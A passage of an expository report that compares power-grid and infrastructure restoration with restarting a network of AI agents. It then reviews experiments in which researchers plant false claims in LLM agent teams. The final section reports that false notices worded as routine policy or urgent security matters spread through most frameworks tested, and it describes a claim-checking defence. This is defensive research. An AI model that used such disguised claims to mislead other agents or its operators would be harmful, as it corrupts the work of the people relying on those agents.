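Another argument for working outwards from what already works is that it can cost less. *Optimal recovery of damaged infrastructure networks* (Gutfraind, Bradonjić and Novikoff, 2012) models a network in which a node becomes cheaper to repair as more of its neighbours return. Suppose a repair costs 12 with no working neighbours, 6 with one and 4 with two. For three nodes in a row, repairing both ends and then the middle costs 28, but going from one end to the other costs 24. On any network without loops, spreading outwards from a single starting point is cheapest if each extra working neighbour lowers the cost by less than the one before. If each neighbour saves the same amount, every order costs the same.

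Both arguments are weaker for agents that can work while cut off from the fleet, because repairing them first would not be wasted effort.

### Quick rules and exact solutions

Nurre and colleagues combined the choice of which links to repair with the scheduling of each crew's repairs, two decisions that planners had often treated separately. The combined problem is called integrated network design and scheduling. The goal is to deliver as much service as possible over the whole repair period, so a plan that restores most customers early can be better than one that finishes all repairs sooner.

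The tests compared the rule for whole chains with an exact solver, a program that searches for the best plan and can prove that no other plan is better. The test networks represented systems in New Hanover County, North Carolina, and the power grid of lower Manhattan.

| Network | Possible repairs or installations | Shortfall of the quick rule | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| County power grid, 377 nodes | 40 | 0 to 0.14% | Best plan in about 3 seconds |
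| County waste water, 543 nodes | 25 | 0.4% to 2.1% | Best plan in under 3 seconds |
| Emergency supplies, 59 nodes | 23 | 2.6% to 7.9% | Best plan in 1 to 10 seconds |
| Manhattan power grid, 1,810 nodes | 695 | At most 1.2% to 16.5%, depending on the case | No better plan in six hours |

The quick rule took about five seconds on the Manhattan network. In one case, the solver ran for a week on an eight-core computer without improving on the rule's plan. A support desk has so few components that an exact search would be easy, but a fleet with hundreds of interlinked faults might need the quick rule.

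These models assume that operators can send electricity along any route they choose, the kind of simplification that Korkali and colleagues criticised in percolation models. Nurre and colleagues therefore tested the county plans with a more realistic approximation of power flow. The quick rule's plans came within about 3% of the best ones. This is reassuring about the order of repair, but the test did not include new cascades during restoration.

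A cruder rule is to repair next whichever link brings the largest immediate gain. Bhatia, Perelman and Ganguly (2018), in *Generalized network recovery based on topology and optimization for realworld systems*, tested this greedy rule on models of two transport networks. On the Indian railway network, methods that optimised the order, including the greedy rule, beat rankings based on each link's position in the network. On Boston's public transport network, a simulated storm removed 17 of 176 links and 80% of the network's function. In that case, repairing first the links with the largest number of shortest routes running through them was about 40% more efficient than the greedy rule.

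Boston's network has few loops, so a large section may reconnect only after several repairs in a row. The greedy rule undervalues the early repairs in such a sequence because their benefit depends on later ones, just as stand-alone value undervalues the identity service. The rule would probably also undervalue early repairs among agents with long chains of prerequisites.

Another way to save time is to do the hard calculations before a disaster. *Deep Learning-based Resource Allocation for Infrastructure Resilience* (2020) trains models on the lowest-cost repair schedules that an optimiser has already found for many damage scenarios. The models would be most useful for new failures that resemble those scenarios.

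### Several owners

The models above assume one planner. In practice, different companies own the power grid, the telephone network and the water system. Similarly, a shop, a model provider and a courier might each own some of the agents or services a customer depends on. *Interdependent Network Restoration* (Sharkey, Cavdaroglu and colleagues, 2014) measured how much service is lost when each owner plans alone.

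They distinguish what a component needs to work from what a crew needs to repair it, and model four kinds of links between repairs, based on events after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The support desk examples are hypothetical.

| Link between repairs | Example after a storm | Possible example at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| One job must finish before another starts | A power crew inspects a fallen line before a road crew clears the debris | Engineers need the identity service to log in to the memory store |
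| One job speeds up another | Pumps with power drain a flooded tunnel faster | Restored logs make it quicker to diagnose the gateway |
| Any one of several jobs is enough | A petrol station needs grid power or a generator | An agent needs either of two model services |
| Missing a deadline creates a new job | A phone mast's generator needs more fuel | Temporary credentials expire and need replacing |

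Two owners can depend on each other without getting stuck. In one of the damage scenarios, power crews had to inspect fallen lines at ten places before road crews could clear the debris, and the power crews could repair the lines only after the debris was cleared. This works because inspection and repair are separate jobs. If repairing the identity service requires logging in through it, its owner could likewise separate emergency access from ordinary access.

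Sharkey and colleagues compared owners who planned separately with a single planner who controlled every crew. The separate owners optimistically assumed that everyone else's services would return immediately. The researchers then let the owners, each still pursuing its own interests, announce their repair plans once and revise them. The table shows how much total performance was lost relative to the single planner.

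| Damage scenario | Crews per owner | Loss without shared plans | Loss after sharing plans once |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hanover County, hurricane | 2 | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| Artificial county, medium damage | 2 | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Artificial county, medium damage | 3 | 14.2% | 3.0% |
| Artificial county, large damage | 2 | 27.9% | 17.7% |
| Artificial county, large damage | 3 | 29.4% | 15.3% |

The hurricane scenario had 69 damaged components in four systems, and the large scenario had 387. Sharing plans recovered about a third to four fifths of the loss while each owner kept control of its own crews.

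More rounds of sharing did not reliably reduce the loss. With large damage and three crews per owner, the loss was 15.3% after one round, 19.4% after two, 14.8% after three and 18.0% after seven. All the owners revised their plans at the same time, so each was responding to plans that the others were about to change. Smith et al. (2017) later used game theory to analyse when such exchanges settle, assuming that each owner has limited information.

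Pessimistic owners, who assumed that a missing service would stay missing until they saw it return, did worse than optimistic ones. With large damage and two crews each, pessimistic owners lost 55.8% if they heard about other owners' repairs only when the work was finished, but 27.9% if they heard when it started. A notice that a repair has begun might therefore be very valuable to companies whose agents depend on one another, and it reveals little about a company's internal systems. The result assumes that the announcements are honest and the repair times predictable.

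### A black-start plan and its operator

Each step in the order of repair must also be physically possible. On a dead power grid, a repaired line is useless without a generator to supply it, and connecting too much demand at once can bring down the part that has just restarted. *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Intentional Threats* (Stamber, Arguello and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimiser built for this problem at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

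The optimiser produces a schedule for switching on each generator, line and connection point. A separate program checks whether every powered island could reach a stable flow of electricity and rules out schedules that fail. A simulated human operator then carries out the chosen schedule on a simulated grid, checking the grid's voltage and frequency and correcting problems before going on.

The operator matters because a schedule can look fast if it requires more simultaneous actions than a person can perform. Stamber and colleagues demonstrated the system on a standard test grid with nine connection points and three generators, and on a larger test grid called RTS-96. They checked the plan for the smaller grid with commercial software. Even RTS-96 is far simpler than a national grid, whose operators follow procedures prepared in advance.

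For agents, the equivalent of the stability check would be to test after each repair that the restored part can carry its load, before more work arrives. Agent networks could keep planning a step separate from checking that it worked, though the optimiser's physical equations would not apply to them.

### Knowing what is broken

Nearly all these models start with a complete list of the damage, which is their least realistic assumption for agents.

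| Model | What it assumes is known |
|---|---|
| Di Muro and colleagues | Which nodes have failed and which of them border the surviving component |
| Nurre and colleagues | Every broken component, its repair time and capacity, and the demand at each node |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Each owner's own damage and repair times, and the current state of the services it receives |
| Stamber and colleagues | The state of the grid when the optimiser plans, although the simulated operator can respond to surprises |

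Stamber and colleagues criticise earlier black-start optimisers for assuming that operators can see and control the whole grid, because a cyberattack might prevent both. A gray failure at a support desk would also hide damage, so an optimiser would leave the degraded component off its repair list.

Recovery depends on more than the number of failed components. Rachunok and Nateghi (2019), in *Interdependent Infrastructure System Risk & Resilience to Natural Hazards*, simulated damage to pairs of networks about the size of an Alabama county's power and gas systems. With the same number of initial failures, recovery took a different course depending on whether the failures were scattered or clustered. In their model, components that had failed directly needed repair, while those that had only lost something they depended on came back without a repair of their own. An engineer who can't tell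 the two apart may spend an hour restarting a gateway that will work again once the identity service is restored.

*A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (Biswas, Çavdar and Geunes, 2024) describes a crew-scheduling method by Tan and colleagues for incomplete damage reports and uncertain repair times. The method still needs estimates of how long repairs take and how much that varies, which the operator of a new agent system may not have. The review also notes that many scheduling models ignore travel between repairs, but this is a much smaller problem for software than for power lines.

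There is little evidence that optimised plans have shortened real outages. Martell, Miles and Choe (2020), in *Modeling of Lifeline Infrastructure Restoration Using Empirical Quantitative Data*, reviewed 54 studies and found that optimisation models placed less emphasis on real data than other approaches did. Several used the same few data sets, including those for lower Manhattan and New Hanover County. The percentages in this section therefore compare plans within a model and do not measure time saved in real restorations.

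Diagnosis can be a job in the schedule. In the six-component example, each hour of delay at the start adds 12 units of loss because both agents are down. If the crew suspects that the model service is healthy after all, it could run a reliable one-hour test first. The test would add 12 units of loss but avoid 24 if it showed that the two-hour repair was unnecessary, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the service is healthy is above 50%. A ten-minute test would add only 2 units, so it would be worthwhile if that chance were above about 8%.

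## How power grids are restored after a blackout

A large power station normally takes electricity from the grid to run its own pumps, fans and controls, so most stations cannot start after a complete blackout. Black-start units, often hydroelectric plants, can start without outside power. Operators rebuild the grid outwards from these plants, or from a neighbouring grid that still has power.

Two North American grid operators describe the procedure in detail. PJM (2026), which runs the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States, sets out its rules in *Manual 36*. Ontario's operator, IESO (2025), works through an imaginary blackout from start to finish in a training document, *Guide to Restoration*.

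### Before the power comes back

Operators start by finding out what still works. PJM has them confirm control-room readings by sending out crews or checking other sources, because a switch's position on a screen doesn't show whether the equipment is usable.

The control equipment also needs electricity. PJM requires at least 24 hours of backup power at control centres and eight hours of battery power at major substations. If a substation waits much longer than eight hours for outside power, operators may lose remote control of it.

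The next step is to disconnect customers and power stations from the grid. Many of their circuit breakers stay closed in a blackout, so power sent down a line would reach everything still attached to it, which could overwhelm a small generator. In Ontario, local companies open these breakers without waiting for instructions, and the transmission company starts with those near the black-start plants. IESO sets these actions in advance because its control room has little time early on to speak to most customers and distributors.

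IESO then chooses a starting point, which can be a neighbouring grid, a power station that survived, an area that kept its power or a black-start plant. It prefers the strongest connection, because a source with more spinning machinery absorbs shocks better. The black-start plant completes its own start-up even if restoration begins elsewhere, in case the first plan fails.

### From one plant to the next

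In the Ontario example, a hydroelectric plant starts without outside power. Operators energise a line from it to a substation and another from there to a nuclear station. They also energise lines to gas-fired stations that have tripped and need outside power to restart. PJM calls these routes cranking paths.

Both operators supply nuclear stations early, because a reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down and its cooling systems need electricity. PJM aims to provide this power within four hours, whether or not the station can help to restore customers. A reactor that has shut down usually can't help soon, because it needs two independent outside supplies and a steady frequency before it restarts. It normally returns 24 to 48 hours after a controlled shutdown. The reactor in the Ontario example has kept running at partial load to supply itself, so reconnecting it quickly also gives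 the grid a large generator.

Each re-energized line can push the voltage too high, especially at its open end, because a line that carries little power acts like a large capacitor. PJM estimates that its highest-voltage lines produce about 1.7 megavars per mile. Megavars measure reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Operators can absorb the reactive power with special equipment or by connecting some customers. During restoration, PJM generally keeps the voltage between 90% and 105% of normal and leaves its capacitor banks off until about 40% of the load has returned.

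### Why load returns in small blocks

As in any shortage of power, the generators slow down and the frequency falls when a block of customers connects. The energy of the spinning machines covers the difference until the turbines produce more. The frequency at first changes at the rate

df/dt = −f × ΔP/(2HS),

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the new load and S is the capacity of the connected generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If H is four seconds, adding 10 MW to an island with 200 MW of generators makes the frequency fall by about 0.4 Hz per second. On a grid with 20,000 MW, the same block lowers it by only 0.004 Hz per second.

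PJM keeps the frequency between 59.75 and 61.0 Hz during restoration. Adding load lowers the frequency, so operators first raise it slightly above the normal 60 Hz. If it drops to 59.5 Hz, they call on reserves or disconnect customers.

The safe size of a load block depends on the size of the island. PJM tells operators to add load "in small increments", and its rule of thumb for a small island is that disconnecting 6% of the load raises the frequency by 1 Hz. If the rule also works in reverse, adding 1.5% would lower the frequency from 60 to 59.75 Hz. In an island that serves 200 MW, that is 3 MW. Once PJM takes over balancing a joined area, it assumes that a 1% change in load changes the frequency by 0.1 Hz, so adding 2.5% would cause the same drop.

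Each island also has to survive the loss of a generator. PJM limits each generator's output to what the others could cover if it failed, so the largest plant in an island may run well below its capacity.

Blocks can also be too small. Large thermal stations that survived the blackout need load soon, because heat stress and other physical limits can slow or prevent their recovery. Once a path reaches them, IESO typically reconnects fairly large blocks of customers. Operators therefore have to add load fast enough to save these stations without bringing down the island.

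### Who gets power first

In the early stages, IESO reconnects load only to run equipment that the restoration needs (including telecommunications and control systems), to control voltage, or to give generators enough load to run steadily. Customers whose loss of power threatens health, safety or the environment have priority, but only if serving them doesn't significantly delay the restoration. These customers must have their own plans for a long outage.

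As a result, customers with no special need can get power before customers who need it more urgently. In the Ontario example, a local distributor on the first path serves no priority customers, but it gets power before a priority customer further away because its load helps steady the voltage and the nuclear station.

In an island that kept some power, IESO first reconnects customers that automatic relays can disconnect again if the frequency falls. This restores the island's protection against another loss of generation. PJM likewise counts load as a reserve if operators can disconnect it within ten minutes.

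Customers may also draw more power than they did before the outage, an effect called cold load pickup. For example, if 900 electric heaters each normally run a third of the time, about 300 are on at any moment. After a long outage every room is cold, so all 900 start together and draw three times their usual power until the rooms warm up. IESO notes that the effect occurs in every season and grows with the length of the outage.

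Once part of the grid is stable, PJM also prioritises a neighbour's request for cranking power, the electricity used to start other plants, over reconnecting more customers in the supplying area. A little power can start a plant that later supplies far more. However, PJM requires its own plan to work without any neighbour's help, a lesson from the North American blackout of 2003. Each area should therefore plan to restore its grid without outside power, while being ready to supply power to its neighbours.

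### Joining islands

Two islands can both run at 60 Hz and still be out of step, with the voltage of one at its peak when the other's is at its lowest. Closing a switch between them at that moment would send a very large current through the switch. PJM has operators adjust the frequency of the smaller island to match the larger one and bring the two voltages as close together as possible. They must also check that the combined area has enough reserves to cover its largest possible loss.

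After the islands join, the larger one controls the frequency, and the smaller one keeps the flow between them at an agreed level. Operators then recalculate the reserves and connect more lines between the two.

IESO warns that a poor match could collapse the whole grid. Restoration would then have to start over, and equipment is more likely to fail the second time. IESO may deliberately shut down a surviving island that it can't control or monitor.

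### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. High voltage made generators disconnect one after another, and automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) presents the factual report of the investigating expert panel, which included representatives of grid operators and regulators from across Europe.

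Spain and Portugal restored power in opposite order, as Gouverneur describes. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and then added black-start plants. Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received power from Spain.

| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Blackout |
| 12:44 | Power from France reaches northern Spain |
| 13:04 | Power from Morocco reaches southern Spain |
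| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear stations have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 17:49 | The Basque and Duero islands in northern Spain join |
| 18:36 | Power from Spain reaches Portugal |
| 19:53 | Catalonia joins the Basque island |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
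| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95% of its demand back |

Spain's nuclear stations had outside power again after about two and a quarter hours, well within PJM's four-hour target.

Power returned to customers much later than to the network. Most of the Spanish electrical islands had joined by about eight in the evening, but only 43% of demand had returned by ten, according to *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* by INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had energised every transmission substation three hours before nearly all demand returned.

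Portugal's black-start plants were a gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro, near Porto, and a hydroelectric station at Castelo de Bode. The Portuguese operator, REN (2025), reconnected customers near these plants first while it prepared to supply hospitals, airports and other priority sites. Ontario's guide has much the same order.

INESC TEC reports that operators in Portugal first reconnected load in blocks of about 5 MW, then 10 MW and then 30 MW. Restoring the 5,900 MW that Portugal had lost would have taken 1,180 blocks of 5 MW, so the blocks had to get larger as the islands grew. In Spain, distribution companies could at first add 25 or 50 MW at a time, according to *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* by the Spanish utility Endesa.

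Several attempts to restore power failed. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the panel's factual report, mentions unsuccessful black-start attempts and lines that tripped repeatedly, but doesn't identify the plants or the causes. Luís Seca of INESC TEC said that restoring load too fast can cause further collapses, and that this happened during the recovery. In southern Spain, the supply from Morocco disconnected unexpectedly at 14:34, and the island there had to restart. Later, a faulty switch kept one of the lines between Spain and Portugal out of use for five hours.

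ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives restoration advice on black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. The trade outlet Digital Substation reports a call for mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after major changes to a plant's voltage regulators or protection systems. Such a change may leave a plant unable to restart the grid, even if it passed its last test.

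### The same steps for agents

The table applies the grid procedure to the support desk from earlier sections. It is an illustration, not a tested method.

| Step on the grid | Possible step at the support desk |
|---|---|
| Inspect equipment | Give each component a test with a known answer, even if its status page looks normal |
| Open the breakers | Pause queues, scheduled jobs and automatic retries |
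| Start a black-start plant | Start the identity service and a simple control program |
| Energise a path to other plants | Start the model service, tool gateway and memory store |
| Supply critical loads | Start the logs, the monitors and the checking agent |
| Add small blocks of load | Release a few customer messages and check every result |
| Stabilise an island | Run the refunds group by itself until its results stay good |
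| Match and join islands | Compare the groups' records and settle any differences before reconnecting them |

The identity service and the control program have to start without the agents, the model service or an ordinary login. Engineers could keep emergency credentials offline and limit them to the restart, because anyone who stole them could get into the desk. The engineers need a way to talk to each other that doesn't run on the failed system. The control program should be ordinary software with a fixed list of steps, since a language model would need the model service it is supposed to restart.

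The backlog after an outage closely resembles cold load pickup. Suppose the desk receives 100 messages an hour and can handle 130. After a three-hour outage, 300 messages are waiting. Because new ones keep arriving, the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and takes ten hours to clear, or longer if customers wrote twice. But the desk can sort its backlog before releasing it, while a grid operator can't tell how urgently each house needs heat. The desk could merge duplicate messages and drop requests that staff have already handled by phone. Load tests have directly examined the separate question of how quickly a model service can take back its traffic.

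The desk might also help another team before serving more of its own customers. For example, a warehouse team's agents might be unable to start without credentials from the desk's identity service. Issuing those credentials takes very little capacity and may bring back the whole team. As on the grid, this makes sense only once the service is stable.

Grid operators restore some load early to steady the system. This is harder to apply to networks of AI agents, because most software runs well with no work to do. Early tasks are useful there because they show whether the system works. A good first batch would contain requests with known answers and actions that are easy to reverse, which may not be the most urgent requests in the queue.

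### Where the comparison breaks down

Every generator in an island can measure the frequency locally, so relays hundreds of miles apart can respond to the same shortage without exchanging messages. Agents have no comparable physical signal. At the support desk, a growing queue can reveal an overload, but nothing similar reveals wrong answers, so engineers have to test for them. A small test can miss a faulty agent. If an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, a batch of 20 will contain no errors 12% of the time. With 50 tasks, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

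Without a shared frequency, groups of agents are also harder to rejoin. On a grid, the smaller island can adjust to the larger because any shared frequency within the safe range will do. A smaller group of agents can't safely adopt the larger group's records, because those records may be false. Suppose that, while the groups are apart, the refunds group pays the customer back for the cracked kettle and the repairs group sends a replacement. Each group's records are consistent, but together they show that the customer received both. Keeping only the newer record would hide one of the two. It is safer to compare both groups' records with the bank's and the courier's, and to have a person decide the cases that remain.

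Software is also easy to copy. Engineers can start a fresh refunds agent on another computer in minutes, without warming up a turbine or replacing a broken part. They can run the old and new copies side by side and keep the better one. They can also rehearse the entire restart on a copy of the desk as often as they like. Grid operators can't shut down a national grid for practice, so they rely on drills, simulations and tests of individual plants. Engineers who run agents therefore have less excuse for an untested restart plan. However, a new copy will still have any fault that was in the model or the instructions.

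The most serious difference is that an agent can carry false memories through a restart. Suppose the refunds agent has wrongly recorded in the memory store that customers no longer need a receipt. Restarting the agent clears its current conversation, but it reads the same note with the next customer and repeats the mistake. The grid procedure offers little help here because turbines don't carry over such errors when they restart.

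Engineers could restore a copy of the memory store from before the false note appeared, but they would have to know when that was. They would also lose every true note written since, including those showing which customers have already received a refund. To avoid this, they could restore the old copy, add recent payments from the payment system's records, and keep the other new notes out of use until someone has checked them. In the meantime, the refunds agent could answer policy questions from the official text, without access to the memory store or permission to make payments.

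## Experiments on how errors spread between agents

In most controlled tests of error spread, researchers plant a false statement in a team of agents and record which agents go on to use it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that researchers plant errors because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in a live system. The teams usually have two to six agents and work on tasks with known answers. These tests measure how often one agent accepts another's error, a rate the contagion models had to assume.

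### Following one false claim

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked single false claims through teams of language-model agents. They count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if the agent's conclusion depends on it. For example, if someone tells the support desk that customers have 90 days to return a kettle when they have 30, a refunds agent adopts the claim if it repeats the figure or approves a refund on day 80 without mentioning the rule. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. The team reaches a false consensus if the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a set level for several rounds.

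In their model, sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim. After one more round of messages, that probability becomes

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)].

Here β is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to a reader in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. Π means the product of the bracketed term over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, which is the chance that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.3 and agent i reads two agents that hold the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

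To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times in each arrangement. They planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact codeword.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
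| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh: every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The mesh has the lowest rate per link, but each agent in it reads four others. Once all four have the codeword, the fifth has an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴) of picking it up in the next round.

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but each fit has two free parameters and only four data points. The spread of a codeword also measures copying more than belief. Nothing in the task contradicts the codeword, which may be why δ is close to zero everywhere.

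The model has a threshold similar to the invasion factor's. An error should grow at first if β times the spectral radius of the link table exceeds δ. The spectral radius is 4 for the mesh, 2 for the star and 0 for the one-way chain. By this test the chain is safe, yet the codeword reached 92% of its agents, so the test is also weak for one-way work with real language models. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

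### Six frameworks and two kinds of hub

Xie and colleagues then tested six common software frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each team. They put a plausible but outdated notice into the instructions of the agent that began the work. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted its claim by the end of every run, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% had. The teams included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop the claim once other agents were using it.

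In both star-shaped frameworks, the whole team adopted the error when it started with the coordinating agent. When it started with a worker, the average adoption rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The wording of the claim also made a large difference. In another test, the researchers planted the error in a single message rather than in an agent's instructions. When the message stated the error plainly, it seldom reached the team's final result, except in one framework on mathematics problems, where it did in 47% of runs. When the message presented the same kind of claim as routine policy or an urgent security matter, the error reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI.

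CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star network, but LangGraph passed on these disguised claims in at least 98% of runs. How a coordinating agent handles what it receives can therefore matter as much as the shape of the network. The fitted β for these runs was also higher for LangGraph, at 0.47 compared with 0.22 for CrewAI. The two chain frameworks also differed widely, with values of 0.59 and 0.99. An operator has to measure β because a diagram of the team isn't enough to determine it.

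Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. In their test, corrections at the second step came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and corrections at the sixth step came after an average of 3.9 rounds. This measures how much work a late correction has to undo, but not how often late corrections fail.

### Checking claims between agents

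The same researchers built a defensive program that sits between the agents and leaves the links unchanged. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

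Most new claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In its lightest mode, the program labels these uncertain and lets them through without adding them to the record. In the middle mode, it checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide, and in the strictest mode it checks all uncertain claims. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three wordings of the false claim.

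| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim tracing, lightest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim tracing, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim tracing, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| Guardrail that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
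| Guard that restricts which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The last two defences often avoided a wrong result by producing no usable result. Claim tracing did much better because it could remove one statement and keep the rest of the message.

The 89% figure is an average. In the worst combination of framework and wording, the lightest mode succeeded in only 58% of runs. With LangGraph and the security wording, stricter checking didn't raise the success rate, which was 77% in all three modes.

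Detection alone did almost nothing to stop errors spreading. With the checks on but the blocking turned off, 3% of final results were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without any defence. The system also used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended one.

The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built and on a small language model, GPT-4o-mini. Many claims at a support desk can't be checked against a knowledge base. A program could check a return period against the official policy, but it couldn't check whether a customer had described a crack accurately. The checks also delay every message. A usable result took 150 seconds on average in the lightest mode and 218 in the strictest, compared with 92 when agents reviewed their own messages.

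### Predicting spread from each agent's response

A single β for a whole team hides differences between its agents, since one may copy an error while another corrects half of it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured these responses separately with a method called REPA and used them to predict how an error would affect the team's final output.

REPA runs each question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input changed and how much its output changed. It does this for four kinds of error: wrong facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant material.

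From these scores, REPA fits two tables of numbers for each agent. Table A describes how changes in the question and in other agents' messages combine to change the agent's input. Table M describes how a change in input becomes a change in output. If f lists the changes in everything the agent reads, the predicted change in its output is

M × A × f.

M has four rows and four columns, so it can also record that one kind of error tends to turn into another, such as when a wrong fact leads an agent to write about the wrong subject.

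REPA then combines the tables along the paths that messages took. In a simplified case with one kind of error, the first agent passes on 80% of a change, two workers each pass on half of what they receive, and a final agent passes on 60% of the change in each worker's report. Each of the two paths contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the predicted change in the final output is 0.48.

If the agents work in a loop, REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate step. Every path then ends, so the method can add up the effects without a threshold.

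Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three models from the Qwen family, with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. They arranged the agents in six ways: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents.

The predictions ranked the test conditions by how strongly the planted error changed the final output, and the rank correlation with the measured order was 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three models, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler method that fitted the final change directly to the initial change, ignoring the steps between, averaged 0.47.

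REPA predicted the size of the change only slightly better than the simpler method did, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test on ten subjects, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. An operator could use REPA to decide which of several designs is most exposed to an error, but not to predict how much damage the error would do.

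The observer is another weak point. In the prediction tests, it was not fully blind because it received information about the planted error and was told to ignore it. A separate check compared observers with the combined judgement of two stronger models. Agreement was good on wrong facts (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but weaker on invented content (0.60). This check also used a different scoring method from the prediction tests.

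The measurements also take some effort. Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 per agent, because another 50 made the estimates only slightly steadier. They would presumably have to repeat the measurements if the model or instructions changed.

### An error that every agent reads

Yu and colleagues also found that, averaged over the six arrangements, a wrong fact in the input that agents share lowered the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error given to a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

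This comparison is the clearest experimental support so far for treating common shocks as a separate danger. However, it does not hold the amount of error constant, because the shared input gives the wrong fact to several agents at once. It therefore shows that shared errors do more harm per fault, but not whether they do more harm per exposed agent.

A better model gave little protection. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement without a planted error, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the shared input was wrong. The size of the loss also depended on the arrangement. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but the feedback loop's only from 34% to 28%.

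The small effect of a local error seems to conflict with the results of Xie and colleagues, whose planted notice spread from one starting point to nearly every agent. However, the studies looked at different outcomes, and an agent can repeat a false statement without changing the team's final answer. The other agents also had different evidence available. In the test by Yu and colleagues, agents that read the shared input still had the correct version, whereas agents had little means of checking the change described in the outdated notice.

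### More links, same rate of acceptance

Niu and colleagues tested the effect of extra links among six agents, all copies of the model grok-4.3. They linked each agent to two others in a ring, then to four others, and finally to all five others. The agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers, and in each trial the researchers made one agent spread the wrong answer.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the wrong answer at once | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it |
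|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The figures for total spread come from 12 of the questions, which the researchers followed until the wrong answer stopped spreading.

Extra links spread the error to more agents only by exposing more agents to it. An exposed agent was as likely to accept the error as it was with fewer links. This matches the paper's theoretical assumption that each link carries a fixed amount of traffic.

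The constant one third is a result of the experiment's design, though, not a finding about the model. Each of the six agents had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the false report always had a stated reliability of 80%. The two agents whose sources were below 80% accepted the false report, the one whose source was exactly 80% said it was unsure, and the three with more reliable sources kept the right answer. The model followed this pattern in all 420 decisions.

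The levelling-off in the last column also follows from the experiment's rules. Each agent answered only once, when it first saw the false report. In the fully linked network, every agent saw it in the first round, so it could not spread later. Real agents may see a claim several times and accept it after first rejecting it. The experiment shows that a real model can carry out the mechanism in the theory, but it does not measure how readily agents believe each other without being told how reliable a source is.

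### Chains that remove errors

Passing answers along a chain of agents does not always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers planted no errors, so any that appeared were the models' own. They split the answers into single claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, from 0 to 1.

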